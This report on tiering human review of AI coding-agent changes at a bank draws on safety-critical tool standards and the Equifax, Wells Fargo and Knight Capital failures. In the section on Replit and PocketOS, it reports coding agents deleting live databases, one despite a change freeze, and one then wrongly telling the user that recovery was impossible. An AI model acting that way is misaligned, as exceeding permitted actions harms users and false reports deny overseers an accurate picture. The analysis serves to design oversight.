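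Most tools can introduce or miss errors, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, so a tool's rating depends mostly on whether those errors would be caught. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), published by the German electronics industry association ZVEI, gives worked examples. A code generator is rated level 3 if nobody checks its output, but level 1 if engineers fully verify its code with tests, reviews and static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it). ZVEI also warns that removing a check from the process can invalidate a tool's rating.

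The bank's pipeline could introduce an error into the loan service by deploying the wrong version, or miss one by skipping a test. Its rating therefore depends on whether anything else would reveal the failure. In one of ZVEI's examples, a tool that stores software versions might supply the wrong one. Engineers guard against this by comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with a record in an external database. The bank could similarly compare the live loan service's checksum with the approved version's checksum, stored where the pipeline can't edit it. This would reveal a wrong version but not a skipped test, because the approved version could itself be faulty.

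The rating also depends on how a tool is used. A change to retry logic may need no human approval in a pipeline that sends experimental code to a test environment, but the same change needs approval in the pipeline that releases the loan service. Kang's other pipeline example is for a test environment, where Tier 3 looks reasonable as long as nobody uses its results to clear credit code for release.

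Aviation's tool standard, DO-330, requires qualification when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required development step and nobody verifies its output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains this rule, but it is an educational paper rather than official guidance, published by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for the bodies that publish the standard. Compilers usually don't need qualification because developers test the compiled programs. A tool that generates source code from diagrams for the most critical aircraft software must meet 76 objectives if nobody reviews the code against the diagrams, while a tool that can miss errors but not introduce them usually has to meet 14.

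The code generator is in much the same position as the bank's coding agent. If the agent turns a product manager's request into a credit rule and nobody compares the two, the bank is using an unqualified generator with unverified output. Under the aircraft software standard quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, qualification should provide confidence "at least equivalent to that of the processes" a tool replaces. A bank would probably struggle to show that for an agent whose behaviour may change with each new model, so human review is the more practical option. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) observes that safety-critical industries already accept uncertified tools when qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. *Generation and Verification* (2026) reports that developers of safety-critical car software also review every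 change, trace it to a requirement and check it against coding standards before they commit it.

DO-330 would divide the bank's pipeline by task. The part that builds the loan service could insert an error, so its qualification level would depend on how critical the loan service is, unless someone independently verified what it built. The part that runs the tests could only miss an error, so its requirements would be lighter. Those requirements get stricter, though, for the two most critical classes of aircraft software when developers use a test tool's results to justify dropping other checks. By analogy, a bank that lets a passing test suite replace human review should control changes to that suite more tightly than a bank that uses both.

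Tools can also build other tools. An agent might write the script that generates the pipeline's settings, which raises the question of how far back the bank has to check. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains how DO-330 handles this. A tool that can introduce an error into a second tool's output needs the same qualification level as the second tool if nobody verifies the output. A tool that can only miss errors needs the lowest level, and the tools used to make it need no qualification. The bank can therefore stop tracing back when it reaches a tool whose output someone checks or one that can only miss errors.

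### Freedom from interference

Car makers face a related problem when important and unimportant software run on the same computer. Each may work well alone, but a fault in the unimportant software can overwrite the important software's memory or use up its processing time. ISO 26262 calls the absence of such cascading failures "freedom from interference".

ZVEI compares software whose parts require different safety levels to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Engineers can develop all the software on the computer to the highest level that any part requires. They can develop the less critical parts to a lower level only if they show that those parts can't interfere with the critical ones, or that the system would detect any interference and stay safe.

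Strictly, the idea applies to parts of the same product. *A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017) quotes the standard's definition of a cascading failure, which refers to elements "of the same item", and the pipeline isn't part of the loan service. But the pipeline runs jobs for every team at the bank. If those jobs share scripts, passwords and build machines, an agent working on the mobile app can change how the pipeline builds the loan service by editing a shared script.

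Like a car maker, the bank can then either treat every change to the pipeline as a change to credit software or separate the jobs. If it separates them, the loan service would get its own build machines and passwords, with instructions that the app team's agent can't edit. ZVEI notes that the mechanism keeping the parts separate must itself meet the highest level. At the bank, a person must therefore approve any change to the permissions that keep the app team's agent out, even though these changes look like routine internal administration.

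When a critical calculation uses data that has passed through less trusted software, ZVEI suggests checking whether the values are plausible. For example, a car that was moving at 100 km/h can't have stopped 20 milliseconds later. The same kind of check suits the nightly feed. If 3% of tonight's scores are zero and none were last night, the loan service should reject the file before it uses the scores to refuse anyone a loan.

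Separation can take a lot of work. ZVEI warns that it adds complexity, especially in older software whose critical and ordinary parts are tightly connected, which probably describes a bank's loan service. Analog Devices' *Freedom from interference control of mixed ASIL criticalities* describes the analysis needed to demonstrate separation as resource-intensive. If a bank's pipeline rarely changes, reviewing every change to it might take less work than separation.

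Kang's procedure puts an internal change in Tier 3 unless the analysis finds a path to a strategic function, whereas the car makers' rule keeps shared software at the highest level until someone shows that it is separate. The car makers' rule is better for the pipeline and the tests that control credit code, because the call map will never show how they affect the loan service. But applying it to all the bank's internal software would bring back most of the review work that Kang wants to avoid.

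### What "internal" describes

"Internal" describes who uses a piece of software, not what the software can affect. Only staff use the date library, the nightly feed and the pipeline, yet each can change who gets a loan.

A bank can keep its function list for the loan service and add a short assessment of each internal tool that touches credit software, credit data or the people who supervise lending. The assessment should record whether a fault in the tool could change a credit decision and, if so, what outside the tool would reveal the fault before it harmed applicants. If nothing would, changes to the tool need the same approval as changes to the loan service. The bank would assess each use of a tool once and reassess it when that use changes, so engineers could still look up the required approval for most changes.

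This is less clear than the list. Engineers can disagree about whether a dashboard affects lending, and one with a deadline will be tempted to argue that it doesn't, so someone outside the team that wants the release should make the assessment. The bank will also miss some links however carefully it looks, as it would with the analyst's spreadsheet.

Under the FAA's circular, developers who modify previously approved aircraft software analyse the impact of the change to decide what they need to verify again. For small edits to software already on the list, a bank could likewise let an automatic comparison clear the corrected comment, as long as a person approves any change to the comparison tool.

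## Customer impact as a criterion

Once a bank knows that a fault in some piece of code could change a credit decision, it still has to judge how much harm the fault would do. Customer impact is that harm, and it has four parts:

- **Severity:** what the fault costs one person, from a moment's confusion to a lost house purchase.
- **Number affected:** how many people it reaches before somebody fixes it.
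- **Who is affected:** whether the harm falls evenly or mostly on one group, such as recent immigrants.
- **Chance to notice and contest:** whether those people can tell that something went wrong and get it corrected.

### Impact and proximity

Kang's framework measures none of these directly and instead rates code's proximity to customers as direct, indirect or internal. Direct code affects the systems that customers use, indirect code supports those systems, and internal code does neither. He describes Tier 2 as covering "customer-impacting" code, but direct proximity is enough to put a change there, so the mobile app's date filter qualifies even though a fault in it would usually do little harm.

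If the agent writes the filter so that a search for March leaves out the 31st, a customer who paid her rent that day won't find the payment until she widens the dates. She will be annoyed and may complain. The date-library fault from the previous section, which counts one month too few since a missed payment, is much harder to notice. The applicant gets a letter refusing her loan because the missed payment was too recent, and she probably believes it.

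| Fault | Proximity | Harm to one person | Would she notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app's March filter omits the 31st | Direct | Brief confusion | Probably, and quickly |
| The date library counts one month too few | Indirect at most | Wrongful refusal | Rarely |
| The nightly feed stores missing scores as zero | Indirect at most | Wrongful refusal | Perhaps, if the letter shows her score |
| The refusal letter prints the wrong reason | Direct | Months spent fixing the wrong problem | Rarely |

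Proximity has the advantage that an engineer can read it off a diagram of the bank's systems without predicting anything. Because Kang checks function first, proximity affects the tier only for code outside the listed strategic functions.

### The Equifax coding error

Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, collects people's borrowing records and sells reports and scores to lenders. In March 2022 it changed some code on a server and, as a result, sold wrong credit scores for about three weeks. The case is a well-documented example of a fault in infrastructure code harming people who never used the system. It predates today's coding agents, so it doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes.

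The fullest official account is the *Consent Order* (2025) that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued to settle its case against Equifax. On 17 March, Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server, which calculates scores. Some scoring models use inputs that depend on the current date, and after the change the server calculated some of these from a fixed date instead, so the models ran on wrong inputs. Equifax also sold some of those inputs separately, so scores that other firms calculated from them may have been wrong too. The CFPB attributes the error to "test code" that Equifax had introduced into the live system.

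Equifax began investigating on 22 March, partly fixed the fault on 6 April and fully fixed it on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). The partial fix probably explains why the company has given two end dates. It gave 6 April in an August 2022 statement (Equifax, 2022) and 8 April in an August 2026 statement reported by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

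Most scores didn't change. The mortgage company Fannie Mae (2022) told lenders that, according to Equifax, the error may have affected about 12% of the scores based on Equifax's data in that period. But Equifax's analysis, which the CFPB cites, found that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax publicly reported fewer than 300,000 shifts of at least 25 points, which presumably include scores that rose. The Pennsylvania Attorney General adds that Equifax's estimate for that state, about 51,000 people with lower scores, left out an unknown number of "soft" inquiries, which don't appear on a credit report.

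It is less clear how many people lost a loan or paid more for one. Equifax said only a small number may have received a different credit decision (Fortune, 2022), while the CFPB says thousands may have been offered worse terms. A credit bureau can count the scores it got wrong, but lenders decide whether to lend and on what terms.

The harm to one person could be large. The *Jenkins v. Equifax Complaint* alleges that a Florida woman was refused a pre-approved car loan in April 2022 because her credit score was wrong by 130 points. According to the complaint, she had expected to pay about $350 a month and ended up paying $252 every two weeks, or roughly $546 a month. Equifax denies liability in the class action over the error, according to the *Settlement Agreement* (2026).

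Lenders then had to work out which loans to correct. In a letter titled *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), Fannie Mae told the lenders whose mortgages it buys that they didn't have to reassess a loan because of this error alone. Fannie Mae would use corrected scores to determine each loan's price adjustments. According to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*, Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that gave people the rates they should have had, and dozens did so. Equifax estimated that more than 77,000 New Yorkers' scores had wrongly fallen.

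These remedies repriced loans and insurance policies that people already had, so they did not help an applicant who had been refused a loan. She would also have struggled to discover the error. Equifax sent updated scores to lenders but declined to tell CNN how people could find out whether their own scores had been wrong, KTVZ reported. Her credit report would have shown nothing to dispute, because its records were unchanged and only the score calculation was wrong.

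Equifax settled with New York for $725,000 and with Pennsylvania for $485,000. The CFPB fined it $15 million for both the coding error and failures in handling disputes. The largest sum is the $100 million class settlement, which a federal court preliminarily approved on 17 August 2026, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). DiCello Levitt, a law firm for the plaintiffs, says about 4 million people were affected, which would work out to $25 each before costs. That count comes from neither Equifax nor a regulator, and it presumably includes people whose scores fell by only a few points.

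Kang's procedure could have rated this change too low. Equifax doesn't approve loans, so on a literal reading of the Bank of Thailand's list its server performs no strategic function. Its proximity depends on who counts as the customer. If the customers are lenders, proximity is direct and a person must approve deployment. If they are the people being scored, proximity is indirect, and the change reaches Tier 2 on that basis only if its effects are irreversible or the agent worked with personal data. The agent may not have done so, since it can edit date-handling code without seeing anyone's records. An impact rating avoids this problem because it covers everyone a fault could harm, whether or not they are customers.

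### When every decision looks reasonable

A change to lending code can also treat a group of people worse even when no single decision looks wrong. Suppose a product manager asks for a simpler affordability check, and the agent writes one that counts only an applicant's largest source of income. The service now refuses some people with two jobs. The stated reason for each refusal is that income is too low for the loan, and the figures in the file support it.

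In two hypothetical groups of 1,000 applicants each, A and B, the old rule approved 600 people per group. The new rule refuses 30 of those people in group A and 120 in group B, where second jobs are more common. The approval rate falls from 60% in both groups to 57% in A and 48% in B.

A careful reviewer would see that the code ignores second incomes, and she might object. But she couldn't work out the nine-point gap from the code, because the gap depends on who applies. The code doesn't mention race, sex or age, and it may do exactly what the product manager requested.

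Outcome testing could reveal the gap before release. The bank runs last month's applications through the old and new versions, lists everyone whose result changed, and compares the groups. Both versions process the same applications, so a difference in approvals can't come from a change in who applied. But American lenders generally may not ask about race or sex for an ordinary personal loan, so they have to estimate them from names and addresses, and past applicants may not resemble future ones. A gap also doesn't prove the rule is wrong, so somebody has to decide whether the bank has a good enough reason for it. The person approving this change therefore needs the test results as well as the diff.

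An American bank now has a weaker legal reason to run such a test. The rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act used to include an "effects test", which covered neutral practices that disproportionately harmed a group, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. The CFPB removed the effects test effective 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but that doesn't cover a rule that ignores second jobs by oversight.

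Singapore's regulator is asking for more attention to outcomes. In its October 2026 guidelines, it singles out credit decisions as an area where AI may unfairly deny people services, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The guidelines concern a firm's use of AI, so it is unclear whether they cover an ordinary income rule written by an agent, but the applicant with two jobs loses her loan whether or not they do.

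### Reasons for refusal

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. If the lender used a credit score, it must normally disclose the score too. This notice is often an applicant's only chance to discover a fault. The Florida car buyer says she learned of the wrong score from her refusal letter.

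Using AI doesn't remove the duty. The OCC's framework scores uses of AI partly on whether a bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for these notices, according to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). With agent-written rules, the reasons should be easy to trace because each refusal comes from a line of code that somebody can read, but they can still be false.

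Sometimes the reason in the letter matches the calculation, but the calculation is wrong. The date-library fault produces a letter citing a missed payment in the past 24 months when the payment was missed before then. With the nightly feed, people with no score on file get a letter saying their score is too low. Something similar may have happened with Equifax's data. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores*, which relies on an unnamed industry source, lists the age of a person's oldest account among the facts that may have been wrong. A lender that gave "credit history too short" as its reason could have been repeating that error.

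In other cases the customer is given the wrong reason for a correct decision. Suppose a loan service numbers each failed check, and a separate program turns the numbers into sentences for the refusal letter. Check 7 is too much debt and check 8 is too short a credit history. An agent inserts a new check at 7, which makes the debt check number 8, but nobody updates the letter program. An applicant with too much debt is now told that her credit history is too short. She waits a year, applies again and is refused because she still has too much debt.

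A test that looks only at approvals and refusals will miss a refusal letter that gives the wrong reason. To catch this fault, the bank can create a test applicant for each reason who fails only that check, then compare the letter with the check that failed. A bank that classifies its software by function should therefore include the letter program with credit approval, even though the program doesn't make credit decisions.

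### Rating impact before release

One objection to using impact is that nobody knows it in advance. The bank has to choose the level of review before the code runs, and an engineer who knew that her change would wrongly refuse 400 people would fix it. Equifax could count the affected scores only afterward. The bank can at least identify function and proximity beforehand.

A bank may not be able to predict the actual harm from a fault, but it can estimate an upper limit. It needs to know how many decisions the code would handle before someone fixed the fault, and the worst possible result of each. The fictional loan service handles 2,000 applications a day. If a fault lasted 22 days, as Equifax's did, it could affect 44,000 applications, and the worst result for each is probably a wrongful refusal or a loan the applicant can't afford. The date filter might reach more people, say 300,000 app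 users a month, but at worst someone misses a payment in the list and pays a bill twice. That is much less severe, so the bank shouldn't rank changes by number alone.

The worst result has to include what people do with the information, as the double payment shows. It also depends on what the code is able to do. If the filter runs with permission to move money, its worst result is worse than a confusing list. The bank can assume the lower limit only if something outside the filter prevents it from making transfers. How long a fault might last is also uncertain, so the bank should estimate it from its record of similar faults, and assume a longer time when customers are unlikely to notice.

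Pennsylvania's settlement with Equifax shows why the wording of such a rule matters. Some of its terms apply to changes that Equifax reasonably expects to "adversely impact" credit scores. Engineers rarely expect their own changes to do harm, so a rule limited to changes expected to do harm would miss many accidents. A broader term requires appropriate review, before deployment, of code "reasonably anticipated to impact consumer credit scores", whether for better or worse.

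Even that wording depends on what people expect, and presumably nobody expected test code to reach the live server. A bank can avoid this guess by basing the limit on where the code runs. Any change deployed to a server that calculates scores, even one labelled as a test, would then get the review appropriate to the worst harm that server could cause. This overrates the risk of harmless edits, such as a corrected comment, unless the bank clears them by automatically comparing the program before and after the edit.

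## Reversibility as a criterion

A change to the loan service could wrongly refuse thousands of people. Engineers can usually roll back the code within minutes, but that doesn't reverse the refusals. The bank still has to find the applicants, decide their applications again and make up for what they lost. Engineers often call a change reversible if they can roll it back, and by that definition such a change may seem safe to release without human review. Kang's definition is stricter, because it asks whether the bank can roll back deployed code without customer harm, and he rates a change to the credit threshold as irreversible.

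### How many people a fault reaches

The number of people a fault harms depends heavily on how long it runs before somebody notices:

*People harmed before the fault is found = decisions per day × error rate × days to detection*

The error rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong because of the fault. If a fault makes the loan service wrongly refuse 1% of its 2,000 daily applications and the bank finds the fault after 30 days, the service will have refused 2,000 × 0.01 × 30 = 600 qualified applicants.

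Rollback speed hardly matters here. The service handles about 14 applications in ten minutes, so during a ten-minute rollback it has roughly a one in seven chance of wrongly refusing one more person. Finding the fault on day 15 would prevent 300 wrongful refusals.

The bank then multiplies the 600 by the share of people it can't return to the position they would have been in without the fault. Suppose a refused applicant can still use the loan if the bank calls her back within ten days, but after that she has lost whatever she wanted the money for. On day 30, the bank can still help the 200 people it refused in the last ten days, but not the other 400, so the share is two thirds. If the bank had found the fault on day 10, it could have helped everyone. Real applicants don't all have the same deadline, and money can compensate some of them later, but slow detection probably increases both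 the share and the total.

Detection time also depends on the error rate. A fault that refused every applicant would probably be noticed within an hour, after about 83 refusals, some of which would have been correct without the fault. A fault that refused one applicant in a hundred could go unnoticed for months and harm far more people.

### Wells Fargo, Knight Capital and Replit

The Wells Fargo, Knight Capital and Replit failures show how much rolling back software can differ from reversing its effects. Only the Replit case involves a coding agent; people wrote the software in the other two.

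Wells Fargo used software to help decide which struggling homeowners could get a loan modification, a change in terms that might let them keep their homes. In a December 2022 order, the CFPB found that errors in the software's formulas had overstated attorneys' fees from at least 2011 until April 2018. As a result, the bank sometimes failed to offer modifications to borrowers who qualified.

The bank learned of the problem in late 2013 but concluded after a review that no borrower had lost a modification because of it. It tried to correct the calculation anyway, and found out only in March 2018 that the correction hadn't worked. If the errors fell evenly across the period, more than half came after the bank first knew of the problem. The true share is probably lower, because foreclosures were more common in the early years.

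Estimates of the harm grew as the bank kept looking. It first reported that it had wrongly denied or not offered a modification to 625 customers, about 400 of whom lost their homes to foreclosure, according to National Mortgage News. In November 2018 it raised the figures to 870 customers and about 545 foreclosures, Fortune (2018) reported. The CFPB later counted about 3,200 mortgage accounts with wrong outcomes but didn't say how many ended in foreclosure. Even the highest count averages little more than one account a day, which a bank of that size could easily miss.

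Wells Fargo could correct the formula and recalculate old cases, but it couldn't simply return a house that somebody else had bought. It offered affected customers mediation, and the CFPB puts the compensation at about $77.2 million, or roughly $24,000 per account. It is also hard to say what each family lost because of the error, since some borrowers would presumably have lost their homes even with a modification. The bank maintained that there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018).

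At Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, the harm took 45 minutes. The details come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued when it settled with the firm:

1. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
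2. The missed server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old code on.
3. On 1 August, customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated the old code.
4. The old code should have stopped once it had filled an order. But Knight had moved the function that counted filled shares in 2005 and hadn't retested the old code, so the server kept sending orders.

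From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades. It lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff made the problem worse by rolling back the new code. While looking for the cause, they uninstalled it from the seven servers where it worked, and incoming orders then activated the old code on those servers too. Stopping the software would not have cancelled the trades, because each one had a counterparty. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had to deliver about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold. Other investors gained or lost money by trading at prices that Knight's orders had moved.

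The Replit case did much less lasting damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. SaaStr lists the losses as 1,206 executives' records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said a rollback couldn't work. He found that it could, as he wrote in posts that LatestLY reproduced, and he got the data back. This rollback restored data as well as code, so it reversed most of the harm, but he still lost the time he had spent without the records. The agent's wrong answer was a separate fault, because a less persistent customer might have given up on recoverable data.

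Data can also be restored too late to help the people who needed it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. Some of those businesses couldn't find records for customers who had arrived to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS didn't get its data back until later.

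The agents acted directly on live systems instead of proposing code for someone to merge, so restricting their access would have prevented both deletions, but reviewing pull requests would not have. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development databases from live ones.

### Making a change easier to undo

A bank can use four measures to reduce the harm from a faulty change or make it easier to repair. Here is what each would do for the fault that wrongly refuses 1% of applicants, assuming that the bank finds it on day 30:

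| Measure | People wrongly refused |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| Release the new version to 5% of applicants | 30 |
| Hold every refusal for two days before sending it | 560 |
| Run the new version beside the old one without acting on its decisions | 0 |
| Keep backups | 600, but the bank can work out who they are |

In a staged release, the bank sends a small share of applications to the new version and the rest to the old one, then increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This works well for faults that crash the service or make it refuse every applicant, because even a small group reveals them quickly.

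The figure of 30 people is too optimistic for a subtle credit fault, because a smaller release also makes the fault harder to detect. Suppose the old version approves 60% of applicants and the fault lowers that to 59%. With 5% of applicants on the new version, the bank would need about 20,000 applications in that group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, using a standard statistical test with a one-in-twenty false alarm rate. If the group receives 100 applications a day, that takes 200 days, by which time the new version has wrongly refused 200 people, which is fewer than 600 but far more than 30.

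Under staged release, two people with identical finances can also get different answers on the same day, which may be hard to explain to the one the bank refuses.

Knight had released its code in stages too, a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the trading programme the code was written for didn't begin until 1 August, so the early stages presumably processed none of the orders that later caused the trouble. A bank that tries a new credit rule on a few hundred applicants will also learn little if none of them has a score near the new minimum.

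In **parallel running**, which engineers also call shadow mode, both versions receive each live application, but only the old version's decision counts. The bank records the new version's decisions and compares them with the old version's. With the 1% fault, the comparison would show 20 extra refusals a day, and a loan officer could look at every one the next morning. The bank doesn't have to wait for a change in the approval rate, because it can see both decisions for the same person.

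This is the best of the four measures for credit decisions, but a simple comparison would miss the 620 fault because the old rule and the faulty new one both refuse an applicant with exactly 620. The bank would first have to work out from the product manager's request which decisions should change. Everyone who scores from 620 to 639 and passes the other checks should go from a refusal to an approval, so the bank could find the fault by seeing that those with 620 are still refused.

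The two versions also need separate copies of anything the agent has changed. If an agent edits the nightly feed so that missing scores become zeros, and both versions read the same database, both will reject the same applicants. The bank has to give the old version the output of the old feed. It also has to stop the new version from sending letters or ordering a second credit report, because the trial must not affect applicants.

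Parallel running uses extra computing power and delays the release by the length of the trial. The bank also can't learn from it whether the people whom only the new version would approve would repay a loan, because they don't receive one.

**Delayed effect.** A delay gives somebody time to cancel an action before it takes effect. Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's database, already gave users 48 hours to cancel a deletion made through its website. Deletions made through its API, the interface that other programs use, took effect at once, and the coding agent had used the API. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

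A two-day hold is usually long enough to catch a deleted database, because people quickly notice that it's missing. Wrongful refusals are harder to notice, so the hold helps only the 40 people whose letters haven't gone out when the bank finds the fault. It helps more if loan officers spend the two days checking refusals. But it also keeps correctly refused applicants waiting when they could be applying elsewhere, and holding approvals too would delay every loan.

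A backup is only useful if the accident that destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the database and its backups with a single call, Live Science reported, and the company had to rely on Railway to recover the data. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which an agent confused a live database with a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data. A bank should therefore keep copies that its agents have no permission to delete, and it should practise restoring them.

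The bank can roll back faulty code in ten minutes, but neither a rollback nor a backup undoes the refusals already issued. If the bank keeps a copy of each application exactly as it stood on the day of the decision, it can run the corrected code on those copies and list the people it wrongly refused. Without the copies, it couldn't identify them, because the nightly feed replaces old credit scores with new ones, and a month later the bank couldn't tell what an applicant's score had been when she applied.

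### Whether reversible code needs less review

If a bank finds faults quickly and can repair their effects, it has a good case for reviewing less code before release. Faster detection also helps with the faults that reviewers miss. A review that stops one in three faulty changes would cut the expected number of wrongful refusals by a third, and so would finding faults after 20 days instead of 30. If faster detection is cheaper, the bank should probably fund it first.

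Corrections also have to wait for approval, like any other change. With the 1% fault, another 20 people miss out on loans each day that a correction waits. The bank can avoid most of that delay by letting engineers roll back without approval. Knight's experience suggests testing the rollback before the release, though, because an older version may no longer work safely with things that have changed since, such as settings or the format of stored data.

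The argument works well for the mobile app's date filter. If the filter leaves out payments made on March 31, customers will probably complain within hours, and the bank can correct the list before many of them act on it. Releasing the code without human review would therefore harm few people.

Reversibility works badly as a criterion for trading software, which can do enormous damage before anyone has time to react. Knight's staff saw the unwanted positions building up when the market opened, and the firm still lost $460 million. An automatic limit would have helped more than a person watching a screen. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions collected, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed that a server had been missed. Before the release, that check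 would have taken a second technician a few minutes.

Faults in credit software, by contrast, can stay hidden for months or years. A bank can discover that it wrongly approved a loan when the borrower misses payments, but it never learns that an applicant it wrongly refused would have paid, because she produces no repayment record. If a fault makes the software refuse the riskier of the qualified applicants, the share of loans that go bad will fall, and a manager who watches that number will think the new version is doing well.

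Applicants rarely notice such faults either, and a fault that is noticed isn't always fixed. Wells Fargo's staff found the error in 2013, judged it harmless and left borrowers exposed to it for more than four years.

But a loan officer can find a coding fault without waiting for repayment records, by comparing refusals with the bank's written lending policy on the day they are made. With the 1% fault, the service refuses about 820 people a day, 20 of them wrongly. If the officer checks 50 refusals chosen at random each day, she has about a 70% chance of seeing at least one wrongful refusal on the first day, and about a 97% chance within three days. At ten minutes each, the checks would take a little over eight hours a day. If she finds the fault on day 3, the service has wrongly refused 60 people instead of 600, and the bank can still call most of them back.

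The calculation assumes that she recognises a wrongful refusal. She might not catch the date-library fault unless she counted the months since the missed payment herself. She would need the credit bureau's original record to spot a missing score that the feed had turned into zero.

A bank that wants to rely on quick detection should therefore measure it. It could plant a known fault in a parallel version that can't affect applicants, and record how long the staff take to find it. They shouldn't know when the test is happening, or they will look harder than usual. If they find the fault within a day or two, the bank has some grounds for lighter review of similar changes. If they take a month, it should treat any change that could wrongly refuse an applicant as hard to reverse, even if its engineers can restore the old code in ten minutes.

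## Combining the criteria into a classification rule

The same change can rate differently on function, customer impact and reversibility. Suppose the fictional bank has a nightly job that deletes old recordings of customers' phone calls. The job serves no strategic function and customers never see it, but nobody can recover a deleted recording. The bank needs a rule that turns such mixed ratings into one answer about who must approve a change. Kang's framework contains one, and it is precise enough that anyone can apply it by hand and find the cases where it goes wrong.

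### The inputs

The rule starts from four ratings of a coding task:

| Input | Possible ratings, riskiest first | What the bank asks |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory impact | Strategic, non-strategic | Does the code affect a function for which a regulator requires human oversight? |
| Customer proximity | Direct, indirect, internal | Does the code affect systems that customers use, support those systems, or do neither? |
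| Reversibility | Irreversible, partial, full | Can the bank roll back the code without customer harm? |
| Data sensitivity | Personal, business, public | Does the material the agent works from include regulated personal data? |

Kang's method also uses a map of software dependencies and a score for how confident the bank is in the four ratings. Kang doesn't explain how to measure confidence. His algorithm calculates it from the ratings alone, so two tasks with the same ratings would always get the same score, even if an engineer had checked one set and guessed the other. This is probably shorthand, but the bank would still have to devise its own measure.

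### The rule, line by line

The bank works down this list and stops at the first line that applies:

1. If regulatory impact is strategic, the task goes to Tier 1.
2. If proximity is direct, it goes to Tier 2.
3. If proximity is indirect and the data is personal, it goes to Tier 2.
4. If proximity is indirect and the change is irreversible, it goes to Tier 2.
5. If confidence in the ratings is below a set threshold, it goes to Tier 1.
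6. If the map shows a path to a strategic function, it goes to Tier 1 when the path is one step long and to Tier 2 when it is longer.
7. Anything left goes to Tier 3.

Tier 1 requires a person to approve both the agent's plan and the deployment, Tier 2 requires approval only for the deployment, and Tier 3 requires no approval. The rule stops at line 1 for a change that lowers the loan threshold, and at line 2 for the mobile app's date filter. A new pipeline for a test environment triggers none of the earlier checks and reaches line 7. Kang also puts a rewrite of a money-laundering screening rule in Tier 1, although the Bank of Thailand functions he lists don't include screening. Presumably his hypothetical bank has added it to its own registry.

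The four inputs allow 54 combinations of ratings. Line 1 assigns a tier to 27 of them and lines 2 to 4 assign one to another 14, so 41 combinations get a tier before the bank considers confidence or dependencies. The other 13 include every combination for internal code that isn't strategic, for which reversibility and data sensitivity don't affect the result. No line uses the ratings "partial" or "business", so the rule treats a partly reversible change like a fully reversible one, and business data like public data.

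### Testing the claimed properties

Kang claims that his rule has three properties. Monotonicity means that raising a risk rating never reduces oversight. Fail-safety means that the rule never puts a task in too low a tier, provided the ratings are correct or the bank's confidence score is low enough to reflect its doubts. Totality means that every task gets exactly one tier.

Totality holds because line 7 covers every task the other lines don't. This is a weak guarantee, since a rule that put every task in Tier 3 would also be total. The other two properties fail when the bank applies the lines in their printed order. The counterexamples and repair below are original analysis and do not come from Kang's paper.

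Monotonicity fails for the date library, which the loan service calls to count the months since a missed payment. Suppose only the bank's own programs use the library, so the bank rates its proximity internal. Lines 2 to 5 don't apply to an edit to the library, and line 6 puts the edit in Tier 1 because the library is one step from credit approval. Then the mobile app starts using the library to show customers when their next payment is due. Proximity rises to direct, and line 2 now puts the same edit in Tier 2. The edit can harm more people, but nobody has to approve the agent's plan any more.

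Kang could reply that the library was strategic all along, because he defines regulatory impact by whether code "affects" a strategic function. That would put the edit in Tier 1 at line 1 and remove the counterexample. But line 6 would then be redundant, because the bank would already have given a strategic rating to any code that line 6 could catch.

Kang's fail-safe does not work for customer-facing code when the bank is unsure whether the code is strategic. One of his examples is an update to the app's money-transfer screen, which he rates as non-strategic. Suppose the agent also edits the check that stops a customer from sending more than her daily limit. Approving transfers is a strategic function, so the task may belong in Tier 1. The bank rates it non-strategic with 50% confidence, below the 90% threshold. The fail-safe should then send it to Tier 1, but because the screen is customer-facing,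 the bank stops at line 2, before the confidence check at line 5.

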